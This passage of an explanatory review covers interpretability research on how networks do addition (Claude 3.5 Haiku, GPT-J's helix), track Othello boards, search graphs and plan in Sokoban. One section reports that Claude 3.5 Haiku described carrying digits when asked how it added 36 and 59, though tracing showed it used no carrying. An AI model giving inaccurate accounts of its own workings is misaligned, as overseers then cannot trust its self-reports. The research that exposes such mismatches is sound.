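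It is less clear whether those neurons do the same job in each form. The researchers applied the labelling method of Nikankin and colleagues to each form separately. On average, only 30.6 per cent of the labelled neurons had exactly the same rule families in all three forms. The figure ranged from 20 per cent for multiplication to 54 per cent for addition. This is still more than the 1 to 5 per cent expected by chance, and partial overlap was high. But in Llama-3-8B, the method labelled only 594 of the 784 shared addition neurons and 424 of the 768 shared division neurons.

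### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model completes "36+59=". Rather than single neurons, they analysed features, which are the units of a second network they had trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs in a more readable form. This network has a normalised error of about 22 per cent, so its features describe the model only approximately.

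"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths for addition. The first estimates the sum's rough size. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92.

The second path computes the last digit of the sum. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5.

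Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the rough path only has to be right to within about 5. An estimate of 92 is enough to choose 95 over 85 and 105. The method doesn't carry a 1 from the units column to the tens column, because the rough path uses the full numbers and its estimate already includes the amount a carry would add.

The table-like feature for 6 and 9 also became active in texts that contain no plus sign, which fits the finding that symbols, word problems and code share neurons. One such text was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The volume number plus 1959 gives 1995, and the feature helped produce the 5. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model's year changed to 1998, which shows that the feature influences the output.

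The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It described column addition, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. When they traced the model's answer in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before, with no carrying.

The researchers attribute the mismatch between how the model adds and how it says it adds to the way it learned each ability. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying. The circuits that do the addition formed during training without anyone describing them. This was one short exchange with one model, but it shows that a fluent and correct account of a method isn't evidence that the model uses it.

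### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) most directly challenged the claim that language models do arithmetic "without algorithms". Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers below 100, looking first at how the models represent numbers and then at their neurons.

They found that the internal vector for a number changes in two ways as the number grows. Part of it moves steadily along a line. The rest goes round circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix:

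helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each T in 2, 5, 10, 100]

The bracket holds nine values, and the matrix C converts them into a vector with as many entries as the model's own vectors. The number 37 lies 37 steps along the line, on the odd side of the first circle, and seven tenths of the way round the circle that repeats every ten numbers, at the same point as 7, 17 and 27.

To test whether the model uses the helix to add, researchers ran it on a sum with a different first number and replaced its internal state for that number with the helix for the correct one. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the real state and 6.13 when they used a standard statistical compression of the real state to nine values. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, which suggests that the formula isn't so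 flexible that it would fit any data. But the helix did worse than the compression on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so the number vectors must contain structure that the helix doesn't capture.

For addition, they propose that GPT-J runs a version of the clock algorithm from the modular-addition networks:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the equals sign.
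2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

GPT-J answered 80 per cent of addition prompts correctly using about 1 per cent of its neurons (4,587), with the others fixed at their average values. The inputs to these neurons looked like waves in a, b and a + b, where a and b are the numbers being added. When fitted waves replaced the real inputs, the model kept about 75 per cent of that performance.

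Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether a model could add numbers using only their positions along the line, without circles. A straight line explained 99.7 per cent of the variance in GPT-J's number vectors. For sums below 100, however, adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 per cent of the time. Small errors in position are enough to turn 57 into 58, and the circles make neighbouring numbers easier to tell apart.

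The main gap in their account is step 2. They suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities to combine the two helices, but they couldn't isolate that computation. The evidence is also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for a + b recovered less of the answer. They think this model probably uses modified algorithms, possibly because its MLPs are more complicated.

GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46 per cent were 10 too low and 28 per cent were 10 too high. The answers that were 10 too low were no more common on sums that need a carry, which suggests that failing to carry wasn't the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace the errors to step 3, since the final logits rise and fall every ten numbers and so raise the two answers ten away almost as much as the right one. The logits also trend downwards as numbers get larger, which favours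 the lower of the two wrong answers.

### Whether the accounts conflict

A neuron that takes its input from a helix can act as a heuristic, which resolves much of the apparent conflict between the helix and heuristic accounts. Suppose a neuron's input follows the wave cos(2π(s − 8)/10), where s is the sum. The wave is 1 when s ends in 8, 0.81 when it ends in 7 or 9, and 0.31 when it ends in 6 or 0. If the neuron fires only above 0.9, it fires exactly for sums that end in 8, and Nikankin and colleagues would label it a digit-pattern heuristic.

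Range rules can be explained in a similar way. A wave with a period of 100 that peaks at 65 stays above about 0.58 from 50 to 80, and again from 150 to 180. The linear component of the helix can separate those two ranges. A range neuron may therefore apply a threshold to a combination of the period-100 and linear components, and a neuron for even numbers may read the period-2 component.

The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also fit both descriptions. The last-digit path serves the same function as the circle of ten, and the rough path the same function as the line and the slow circle. The Anthropic researchers made this connection and also described several of their features as heuristics of the kind Nikankin and colleagues had found. One would expect errors of exactly ten, like GPT-J's, if the last digit is right and the rough size is slightly off.

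The helix probably underlies many of the heuristics but not all of them. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama3-8B that favours results divisible by 8 and most strongly promotes 192, 384 and 288, but the helix has no circle with period 8. The Anthropic researchers found features for sums that begin with 9 or with 95, and these don't reduce neatly to waves either. The bag-of-heuristics account also covers multiplication and division, while the clock account covers only addition.

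The two accounts differ mainly in how they describe the middle of the computation. In the clock account, GPT-J builds a representation of the sum, which later layers read. This intermediate result, like the carried 1 in column addition, would make the process look more like an algorithm. In the bag-of-heuristics account, the indirect neurons feed the direct ones, but no single procedure coordinates them.

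A good fit for the helix of a + b doesn't decide between these accounts. Once enough neurons have written the last digit, the parity and the rough size of the sum into the residual stream, nine waves and lines in a + b will fit that state well, however the neurons computed it. The deciding evidence would have to come from step 2, which Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. In the small modular-addition networks, Yip and colleagues found that several hundred neurons carried out the matching step, each adding a thin slice to an approximate integral. If GPT-J does something similar, its clock is made of many narrow neurons, and both accounts are correct at different levels of description.

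The two studies also tested different conditions. The detailed clock evidence comes from GPT-J on sums below 200, with a prompt instructing it to output only a number, and it was right 80.5 per cent of the time. Nikankin and colleagues gave GPT-J bare prompts with numbers up to 300, and it was right 23 per cent of the time. Their own detailed evidence comes from Llama3-8B, whose close relative Llama3.1-8B is the model that the clock fits worst. These results suggest that GPT-J is closer to a clock on small sums, and that the Llama models rely more on rules that nobody has reduced to a formula.

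A more revealing experiment would replace the helix for a + b in the middle layers with the helix for a + b + 1 and record the outcome for each sum separately. If later layers use only the helix, nearly every answer should increase by one. If they also use rules that bypass it, some answers should stay the same, and the clock account would not hold for those sums.

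## Tracking the board in Othello

The dispute over arithmetic was about whether a language model computes an intermediate result that its later layers use. This is easier to check in the board game Othello, where the natural intermediate result is the board position and a short program can compute the true position for comparison.

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line (across, down or diagonally) between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. For example, if White has discs on B4 and C4 and Black has one on D4, Black can play A4 and turn B4 and C4 black. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns each square.

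*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares is a token, and the network receives only the moves so far, not the board or the rules. Because the moves are random, the best prediction gives every legal move equal probability. Looking ahead for good moves, as networks that search do, would not improve the network's predictions.

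On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the network's internal vectors whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20 per cent of squares in every layer, while more powerful nonlinear probes were wrong on only 1.7 per cent at best. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then found that a linear probe is enough if discs are labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.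 The network records discs this way rather than by colour, so the labels for black and white discs swap after each move. With the new labels, a linear probe was right on 90.9 per cent of squares in the earliest layer and 99.6 per cent near the end.

They also edited the board inside the network. To change the owner of a disc, they added the probe's direction for the new owner to the network's vectors, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues had obtained similar results with a more complicated method, even for boards that no legal game can reach. One would expect this if later layers work from an intermediate board, just as changing a carry should change the answer to a sum. Yuan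 and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models trained on Othello, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, also learned the layout of the board.

The network doesn't rely only on its internal board to find legal moves, though. From about move 30, it often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board first became correct. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Editing the internal board still worked on late positions, so the network probably uses both the board and the simpler circuits.

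### One neuron's rule about A4

These experiments show that the network represents the board internally and uses that representation, but not how it computes the board or derives the legal moves from it. In 2024 four researchers tried to reverse-engineer both steps. Their best guess was that the network uses a bag of independent heuristics for each.

The network can easily compute whether a square is occupied. Each playable square has a neuron in the first MLP that fires when a player has just moved there, and attention heads bring in information about the squares that players filled earlier.

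Ownership is harder, and here the team traced one rule in full. It belongs to neuron 421 in layer 1 (researchers number the layers from 0 to 7):

If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are not blank, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

The opponent is whoever has just moved, because the network is predicting the other player's reply. In the example above the rule is right, since Black has just played A4, which turned B4 and C4 black, and D4 was already black. A neuron in layer 0 suppresses neuron 421 if B4 is still empty. The layer 0 neuron depends on three attention heads that carry information about whether B4 appears earlier in the list of moves.

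The rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4, or on whether a black disc closes the line. Suppose White holds every square from B4 to H4. Black can then play A4 only by trapping discs along some other line, and B4 and C4 stay white. Neuron 421 fires anyway and pushes the network towards the wrong owner for both squares. The team found that the network still got B4 and C4 right in such cases, but took more layers to do so.

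This rule works only for these particular squares, whereas a programmer would write one flipping rule and apply it across the board. Probes applied after each layer also showed that the network's estimate for a square often swung back and forth through layers 0 to 4 before settling. We would expect this if the network were adding up many rules that are usually right, but this evidence is indirect, and the case for a bag of heuristics in this step depends heavily on one fully traced rule.

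### Detectors for legal moves

The evidence is stronger for the step from the board to the legal moves. A move to G1 is legal if a line of the opponent's discs starts next to G1 and ends at one of the mover's own discs. The team called each such arrangement a board pattern. There are 1,036 of them, with 15 to 18 for each playable square.

They treated each neuron as a detector that fires when its activation passes a threshold, and compared its firings with the patterns on 60,000 positions. They measured the match by F1 score, which combines the share of boards with the pattern on which the neuron fires and the share of its firings that are correct. If a pattern appears on 100 boards and the neuron fires on 99 of them and on one other board, its F1 score is 0.99.

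The team found 610 neurons with an F1 above 0.99, each matching a group of patterns that make the same square a legal move. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2 per cent of all the patterns. Counting any neuron with an F1 above 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6 per cent. These matches are much closer than those in Llama3-8B, where a neuron needed only a 60 per cent overlap with a rule to be labelled with it.

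The ablation effects were small. Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its square by an average of 1.5 percentage points and raised that of each other square by about 0.03 points. On a board with ten legal moves, each should get 10 per cent, so the square's probability would typically fall to about 8.5 per cent. The neurons affect the right square, but no single one determines whether the model treats a move as legal.

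In layer 7 the effect reversed: switching off a pattern neuron raised the probability of its square by an average of 15 points, so these neurons suppress legal moves. The team suggests that the network has to give all legal moves equal probability, so the last layer may hold back moves that earlier layers promoted too strongly.

Other neurons respond to the move number, whatever moves the players have made. The team called them clock neurons and suggested that they help the network estimate which squares are plausible at each stage. A corner, for instance, can't be legal in the first few moves and is much more likely to be legal near the end. The network also gives illegal squares a higher score if they touch an occupied square, which every legal move must do. Both cues favour legal moves on average, though neither is enough to determine whether a particular move is legal.

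A simple program that followed the rules would never make an illegal move. Othello-GPT makes one about once in 10,000 predictions. The team suggested that the errors may come from rare positions that its heuristics handle badly, but didn't test this. They also couldn't rule out a single succinct algorithm operating alongside the heuristics. The coverage figures don't settle the question, because they measure how many patterns have a detector, not how much of the network's computation the detectors account for. Networks of the same size can learn chess, so this one may be larger than Othello requires and have room for special cases that wouldn't fit in a smaller network.

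### Sixty moves in eight layers

The textbook way to find the board is to replay the game, placing each disc and flipping the discs it traps before going on to the next. Each step needs the board from the step before, so a full game takes up to 60 sequential steps. Othello-GPT has 8 layers, and Nanda and colleagues pointed out that a transformer would need 60 to replay a game this way.

Attention doesn't remove this limit. Suppose the network finishes the board for move 19 in layer 5. Attention can then use it for move 20, whose board would be ready in layer 6 at the earliest, and move 21's would be ready in layer 7, the last layer. To track the board through a whole game, the network has to use information about earlier moves before that information is complete. This incomplete information can be a set of guesses that are usually right.

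Some researchers who discussed the 2024 study argued on these grounds that local rules may be close to the best that a network of this shape can do. One added that separate neurons for separate squares may not be wasteful, because a network that checks every square at once needs a copy of the check for each square. A large set of parallel checks could even be an algorithm, if a short description generates them all.

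The argument is plausible, but it doesn't prove that a shallow network has to use heuristics. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) cites a proof that shallow transformers can in theory represent any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. Othello is a finite automaton, but the proof doesn't guarantee that an exact solution would fit into 25 million parameters, or that training would find one. The depth argument also applies mainly to working out the board. Once the board is known, a network can check all the squares at the same time in a few steps, so depth doesn't explain why the detectors for legal moves are imperfect.

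### Later tests of the rules

Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found more uniform behaviour in the attention layers, where most heads attend only to one player's moves and give less weight to older ones. He proposed that these heads copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, with extra weight on moves where that disc flipped. His simulation of this agreed with the real attention layers on 82 per cent of occupied squares, and on up to 97 per cent in some layers and positions. Although he considers it a rough approximation, it suggests that the model computes part of the board with one general operation rather than a collection of separate rules.

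Maar also tested whether single neurons flip discs. One neuron in layer 1, for instance, appeared to handle flips along the diagonal that ends at C2. He defined a rule by the disc that closes the line, the direction and the number of discs flipped, and matched neurons to rules over 10,000 games. For each move, he then ablated every neuron except those whose rule applied. If the matched neurons did the flipping, the network should still have marked the right discs as flipped. In most layers, it did no better than with all the neurons ablated. It did better only in later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that the ablation left many of them on.

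Maar calls this "mild evidence against" the view that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, but notes that he tested only one set of rules and might have had a bug in his code. A bag of heuristics would also tend to do badly on this test, because rules that depend on others to correct their errors would fail without them. The result counts most against the idea that one neuron is enough for each flip.

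*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by a team that included two researchers from the 2024 study, strengthened the case for readable neurons. For each neuron, the team fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how strongly the neuron fires. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees' predictions, but it performed much worse when they removed the neurons. The trees could combine at most four questions, so some of the remaining neurons may follow longer rules.

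They also switched off all the neurons that responded to one pattern making a square legal, and checked the network on boards where that pattern was present and on boards where a different pattern made the same square legal. Leaving out the 12 squares around the centre, where the method worked poorly, they report these results:

| Outcome for the legal square | Targeted pattern present | Other pattern present |
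|---|---|---|
| Probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value | 7.7 per cent of cases | 0.8 per cent |
| Probability fell below 10 per cent of its original value | 34.4 per cent of cases | 7.9 per cent |

The neurons clearly matter more for the pattern their trees describe. But in about two thirds of cases, the square kept more than a tenth of its probability after Singh and colleagues switched off every neuron they could match to the pattern. They conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

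### Whether the network's world is coherent

Predicting legal next moves is a weak test of whether a network has learned a game. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the grid is full. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because a column is almost never full.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two stricter tests based on the network's outputs over many steps. In the compression test, two different histories lead to the same state, and the network should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the histories lead to different states, and the network should identify continuations that are legal after one but not the other.

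Their main example was a set of transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which the data represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The pickup and dropoff points came from real taxi rides. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and some from random walks. Nearly every next turn the networks predicted was legal. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time, and a linear probe could read the current intersection with 91 per cent accuracy. But the map the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk network's directions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

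They then added detours by replacing the network's choice with a random legal one, with a set probability at each step, and checked whether the whole route was still valid. They ran the same tests on Li and colleagues' Othello networks, one trained on random games and one on championship games.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid with 1 per cent detours | Valid with 10 per cent detours |
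|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Manhattan, simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 66 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 99 per cent | 97 per cent |

The Othello network trained on random games, the kind that the 2024 team analyzed, passes almost perfectly. A network can therefore behave as if it had a coherent model of the game even if it computes the board with local rules. The championship network trained on far fewer games (about 140,000 in total, a fifth of them held back for validation), so its failure could come from too little data as well as from the narrow range of positions that experts reach. Data quantity alone doesn't seem to explain the failures in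 the Manhattan experiments, where the simulated-traffic network had about ten times as many routes as the shortest-route network and handled detours no better.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, which tests what a trained network does when it has to learn something new. Their inductive-bias probe retrains the network on many small invented tasks and checks whether its extrapolations depend on the true state. In one experiment, they trained a transformer to predict planets' positions, and it explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance. They then retrained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Across five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. In one, the force depended only on one body's mass, through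 a cosine of a cosine.

For Othello, each invented task randomly assigned a 0 or a 1 to every possible board. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer to two move lists that lead to the same board, and often different answers when the boards differ. The transformer scored 0.703 on the first measure and 0.624 on the second, where 1 is perfect. The same transformer without earlier training on Othello scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning to predict legal moves had not made the transformer rely more on the board in new tasks.

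One reason may be that the networks group together boards with the same legal moves. All five kinds of network the researchers tested were more likely to give the same answer for two different boards if those boards had the same legal moves. When the researchers retrained a network with the Mamba design to output the board itself, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

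This is consistent with the random-game network's good result in 2024, because the two tests measured different things. The earlier test measured which continuations the network allows in the game it was trained on. The later one measured what the network learns when retrained, which depends partly on the retraining itself. Vafa and colleagues see the 2024 reverse-engineering study as support for their view that these networks rely on heuristics. The retraining results fit a network that learned heuristics for finding legal moves, but they can't show how a network computes those moves. A network that used a clean algorithm for legal moves could also do badly when retrained on randomly assigned board labels.

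## Searching graphs and planning in Sokoban

Othello-GPT did not need to look ahead, because the moves in its training games were random. In a maze or a puzzle, a route that starts well can lead to a dead end, and the only way to find out is to follow it or work back from the destination. Textbook search algorithms do this one step at a time and record what they have tried. A network with only a few layers cannot easily carry out a long sequence of steps, so instead of searching, it might just pick moves that tend to lead the right way.

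### Joining stretches of path

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a minimal graph search problem. The input is a randomly ordered list of one-way links between numbered nodes, plus a start and a goal. The links never form a loop. The network has to output the next node on a path from the start to the goal.

Finding a proof in simple logic is the same task, with statements as nodes and if-then rules as links. Suppose Alice is a mammal, and the goal is to prove that she can shiver. The path consists of two rules, that mammals are warm-blooded and that warm-blooded animals can shiver. The rule that mammals have fur also applies to Alice, but it doesn't lead to the goal.

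The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps the network has to search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. In randomly generated graphs the lookahead is usually one or two, and a network trained on such graphs did badly on longer searches. So they built a training set in which every lookahead was equally common and heuristics did not help. After training on 883 million of these examples, with graphs of up to 41 nodes, a six-layer network was nearly perfect at every lookahead up to 20, the longest that fit in its input.

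They propose that the network does this by path merging. Each node's vector stores the set of nodes that can be reached from it. In each layer, attention lets a node copy in the set belonging to a node at the far edge of its own, and the two stretches of path become one. On a chain of eight nodes, where 1 links to 2, 2 links to 3 and so on, the sets grow like this:

| Node | From the list of links | After one merge | After two merges | After three merges |
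|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–5 | 1–8 |
| 2 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 2–6 | 2–8 |
| 3 | 3–4 | 3–5 | 3–7 | 3–8 |
| 4 | 4–5 | 4–6 | 4–8 | 4–8 |
| 5 | 5–6 | 5–7 | 5–8 | 5–8 |

By the second merge, node 1's set already reaches node 3, so node 1 copies node 3's set, which reaches node 5. In the third merge, it copies node 5's set, which by then reaches the end of the chain, seven steps from node 1. Each merge doubles the distance a set can cover, from one step to two, then four, then eight. A network that followed one more link per layer would need six layers.

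Every node does this at once, including nodes irrelevant to the question. This would be wasteful if the nodes were handled one at a time, but attention handles all positions in parallel. Path merging is close to repeated squaring, a standard method that computes all the connections in a graph by doubling path lengths. So it is a recognisable algorithm, though not the step-by-step search that most people would write first.

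To test the proposal on 2,000 problems, the researchers perturbed the network's attention weights one at a time to find which mattered, then used activation swapping to find which node numbers each important weight depended on. They counted a problem as explained if an unbroken series of merges connected every node on the path to the output. Path merging explained almost all the problems in the trained networks, and the method did not find it in an untrained one. But the researchers discarded any attention step that was neither a merge nor a copy from a node reachable from the start or the goal. The result is therefore good evidence that the networks merge paths, but much weaker evidence that they do nothing else, and the researchers accept that the networks may also use other heuristics.

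The trained network also merged less efficiently than the table shows, because many merges didn't join the longest stretches available. For example, node 1 might copy from node 2 in the second merge and reach only node 4. On this chain, the third merge would still complete the path because node 4 already reaches the end. The network had more layers than it needed, so training didn't require it to merge efficiently. Saparov and colleagues think this is why a network trained on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

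Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, give theoretical support for the doubling. They prove that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead when searching a graph, which is 2 steps with three layers, 9 with six and 33 with eight. They construct the weights by hand, so the proof shows that such networks exist. Their proof that training can find a search procedure covers only two-layer networks trained on carefully chosen examples.

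In practice, training often fails to find one. Saparov and colleagues fixed the network at eight layers and trained 14 copies from different random starting weights at each graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of copies that learned the task fell almost to zero. Larger networks showed no consistent advantage on graphs of 31 nodes. Letting the networks write out their steps as a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up, did not solve the problem either. Three layers were enough for that version, but the networks again struggled as graphs grew. All of these networks were tiny compared with language models, and the researchers leave open the possibility that much larger ones, or training that starts with easy graphs, would do better.

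### Shortest paths from a map of the edges

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write out the shortest path between two nodes in graphs of up to 10 nodes, with two-way links and loops allowed. They tested the networks only on graphs that were not in the training data. The networks used a different method from the textbook one the researchers looked for, and showed no evidence of dynamic programming, the family of methods that builds shortest paths out of shorter ones and includes the standard algorithms of Dijkstra and Bellman.

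The network's method resembles reading distances off a map. The first layer gives each edge a position in an abstract space, where edges that are close in the graph tend to be close together. In the second layer, one kind of attention head picks out the edges that touch the current node, and another picks out the edges that touch the target.

The positions resemble those from spectral graph theory, which studies graphs through the eigenvectors of a matrix that records their connections. Cohen and colleagues compared the network's distances between edges with the spectral distances, and for networks with one, two and four heads the similarity was between 0.91 and 0.93 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With eight heads it was 0.83. They then wrote the procedure as an ordinary program:

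1. Compute spectral coordinates for every edge.
2. Measure the distance from each edge at the current node to each edge at the target.
3. Cross the edge that is closest to the target, and repeat from the new node.

In a chain of five nodes, A to E, with one coordinate per edge, AB is at 0.58, BC at 0.41, CD at −0.41 and DE at −0.58. To get from B to E, the program compares the two edges at B with the one at E, without counting steps or exploring branches. BC is 0.99 away from DE and AB is 1.15 away, so the program moves to C.

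This program found a shortest path in 99.32 per cent of the test problems, and the network's own accuracy was 99.42 per cent. One coordinate was enough for about 80 per cent of graphs, and the researchers used more for the rest. They describe the count as the number needed for the program to succeed, which suggests that they chose it for each graph using the right answer, which the network doesn't have. The closeness of the two figures is therefore less telling than it looks. The researchers also didn't change the edge positions inside the network to see whether its route changed too, so the evidence is a correlation plus some suggestive attention patterns.

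One prediction, about vector length, was correct. Full spectral coordinates need about as many dimensions as the graph has edges, and a 10-node graph has up to 45 edges. Networks with vectors of length 64 or more learned the task, while one with length 32 failed until the researchers capped the number of edges at 25. The network also did worst when several routes were only slightly longer than the best one, which is where an approximate distance would be least reliable.

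Whether a network can lay out such a map may depend on the graph. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found that transformers learned to tell almost perfectly whether two points of a grid are connected, but failed to generalise on sets of separate chains. The paper suggests this is because a grid, unlike the chains, fits into a few dimensions.

The network's design also matters. *MINAR* (2026) studied a graph neural network, which passes information only along the links of the graph. When the network learned to predict shortest distances, its circuit matched the Bellman-Ford algorithm, in which each node repeatedly updates its distance using its neighbours' distances. The network's structure is already close to that algorithm. Even so, a network that had to learn Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search together used shortcuts.

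Mazes are graphs drawn on a grid. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers used a linear method to decode a maze's connections from a trained transformer and found "adjacency heads" that follow the maze's layout. These findings show that the network represents the maze, but not how it finds a path through it. *TACIT* (2026) reports a maze model whose whole solution appears at once, from entrance to exit. However, this result comes from only 20 mazes, and the order in which a path appears in the output is weak evidence of how the network computed it.

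### Sokoban and the network that plays it

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player in a walled grid has to push boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level impossible to solve. The levels in the studies below have 8 by 8 playable squares, four boxes and four targets. A good player has to plan the order of the boxes, the route for each one, and where to stand for each push.

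The network researchers have studied most closely is a 2019 design called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It has three layers, each with 32 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. To update a square, a layer reads the 3 by 3 block of squares around it and applies a small set of weights, known as a filter or kernel. It uses the same filters for every square, so a rule learned in one corner applies across the board, unlike the rule about A4 in Othello-GPT. The network runs all three layers three times before each move and keeps its channel values from one move to the next.

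Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied a network trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to reward. The network gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step. The training was model-free, meaning nobody gave the network a simulator of the game or told it to plan.

The DRC was long known to behave as if it planned. For example, it solves more levels when given extra time at the start. But a large collection of heuristics could also benefit from extra rounds of computation, so this behavior didn't settle how the network works internally.

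### Reading and editing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a network as planning only if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They then trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never".

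The probes predicted far better from the network's internal state than from a picture of the board. When drawn as arrows on the squares, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. As the network computed, some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often several at once. In one level, the arrows first followed an obvious but blocked route, then switched to a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the arrows matched its later moves more and more closely.

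Those observations are mostly individual examples, and the arrows are predictions that the network might not use. For a stronger test, the researchers edited the arrows in levels designed with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the squares of the short route, and an arrow pointing along the long route at its first square. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

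| Layer edited | Player takes the long way | Same, random edit | Box goes the long way | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 per cent | 33.7 per cent | 56.2 per cent | 31.5 per cent |
| 2 | 90.1 per cent | 29.8 per cent | 72.7 per cent | 30.9 per cent |
| 3 | 98.8 per cent | 27.8 per cent | 80.6 per cent | 4.1 per cent |

Random edits worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between runs, so some of the effect may come from disrupting the short route. But the real edits did much better in every layer. The network also began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the point in training when its plans became decodable with the probes, as one would expect if the plans produced the benefit.

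### How filters build a route

Bush and colleagues showed that the plan exists and matters, but not which weights produce it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked that out for a large part of another DRC network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They found that the plan is easier to read than the probes suggested, because many single channels each stand for one direction of movement. A high value on a square means that a box (or the player) will leave that square in that direction. Of the 96 channels, 20 track box movements, 10 track the player's and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels.

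To test the path channels, the researchers erased the values they had stored from the previous step, so the network had to recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

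The route itself comes from repeated use of small filters. Imagine a corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6, so that the box has to leave squares 1 to 5 to the right. The filters that read the board switch on the "push right" channel at square 1, because a box is there, and at square 5, because the target is next to it. A forward filter then switches on any square whose left-hand neighbour is on, and a backward filter does the same for any square whose right-hand neighbour is on:

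| Squares where "push right" is on | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
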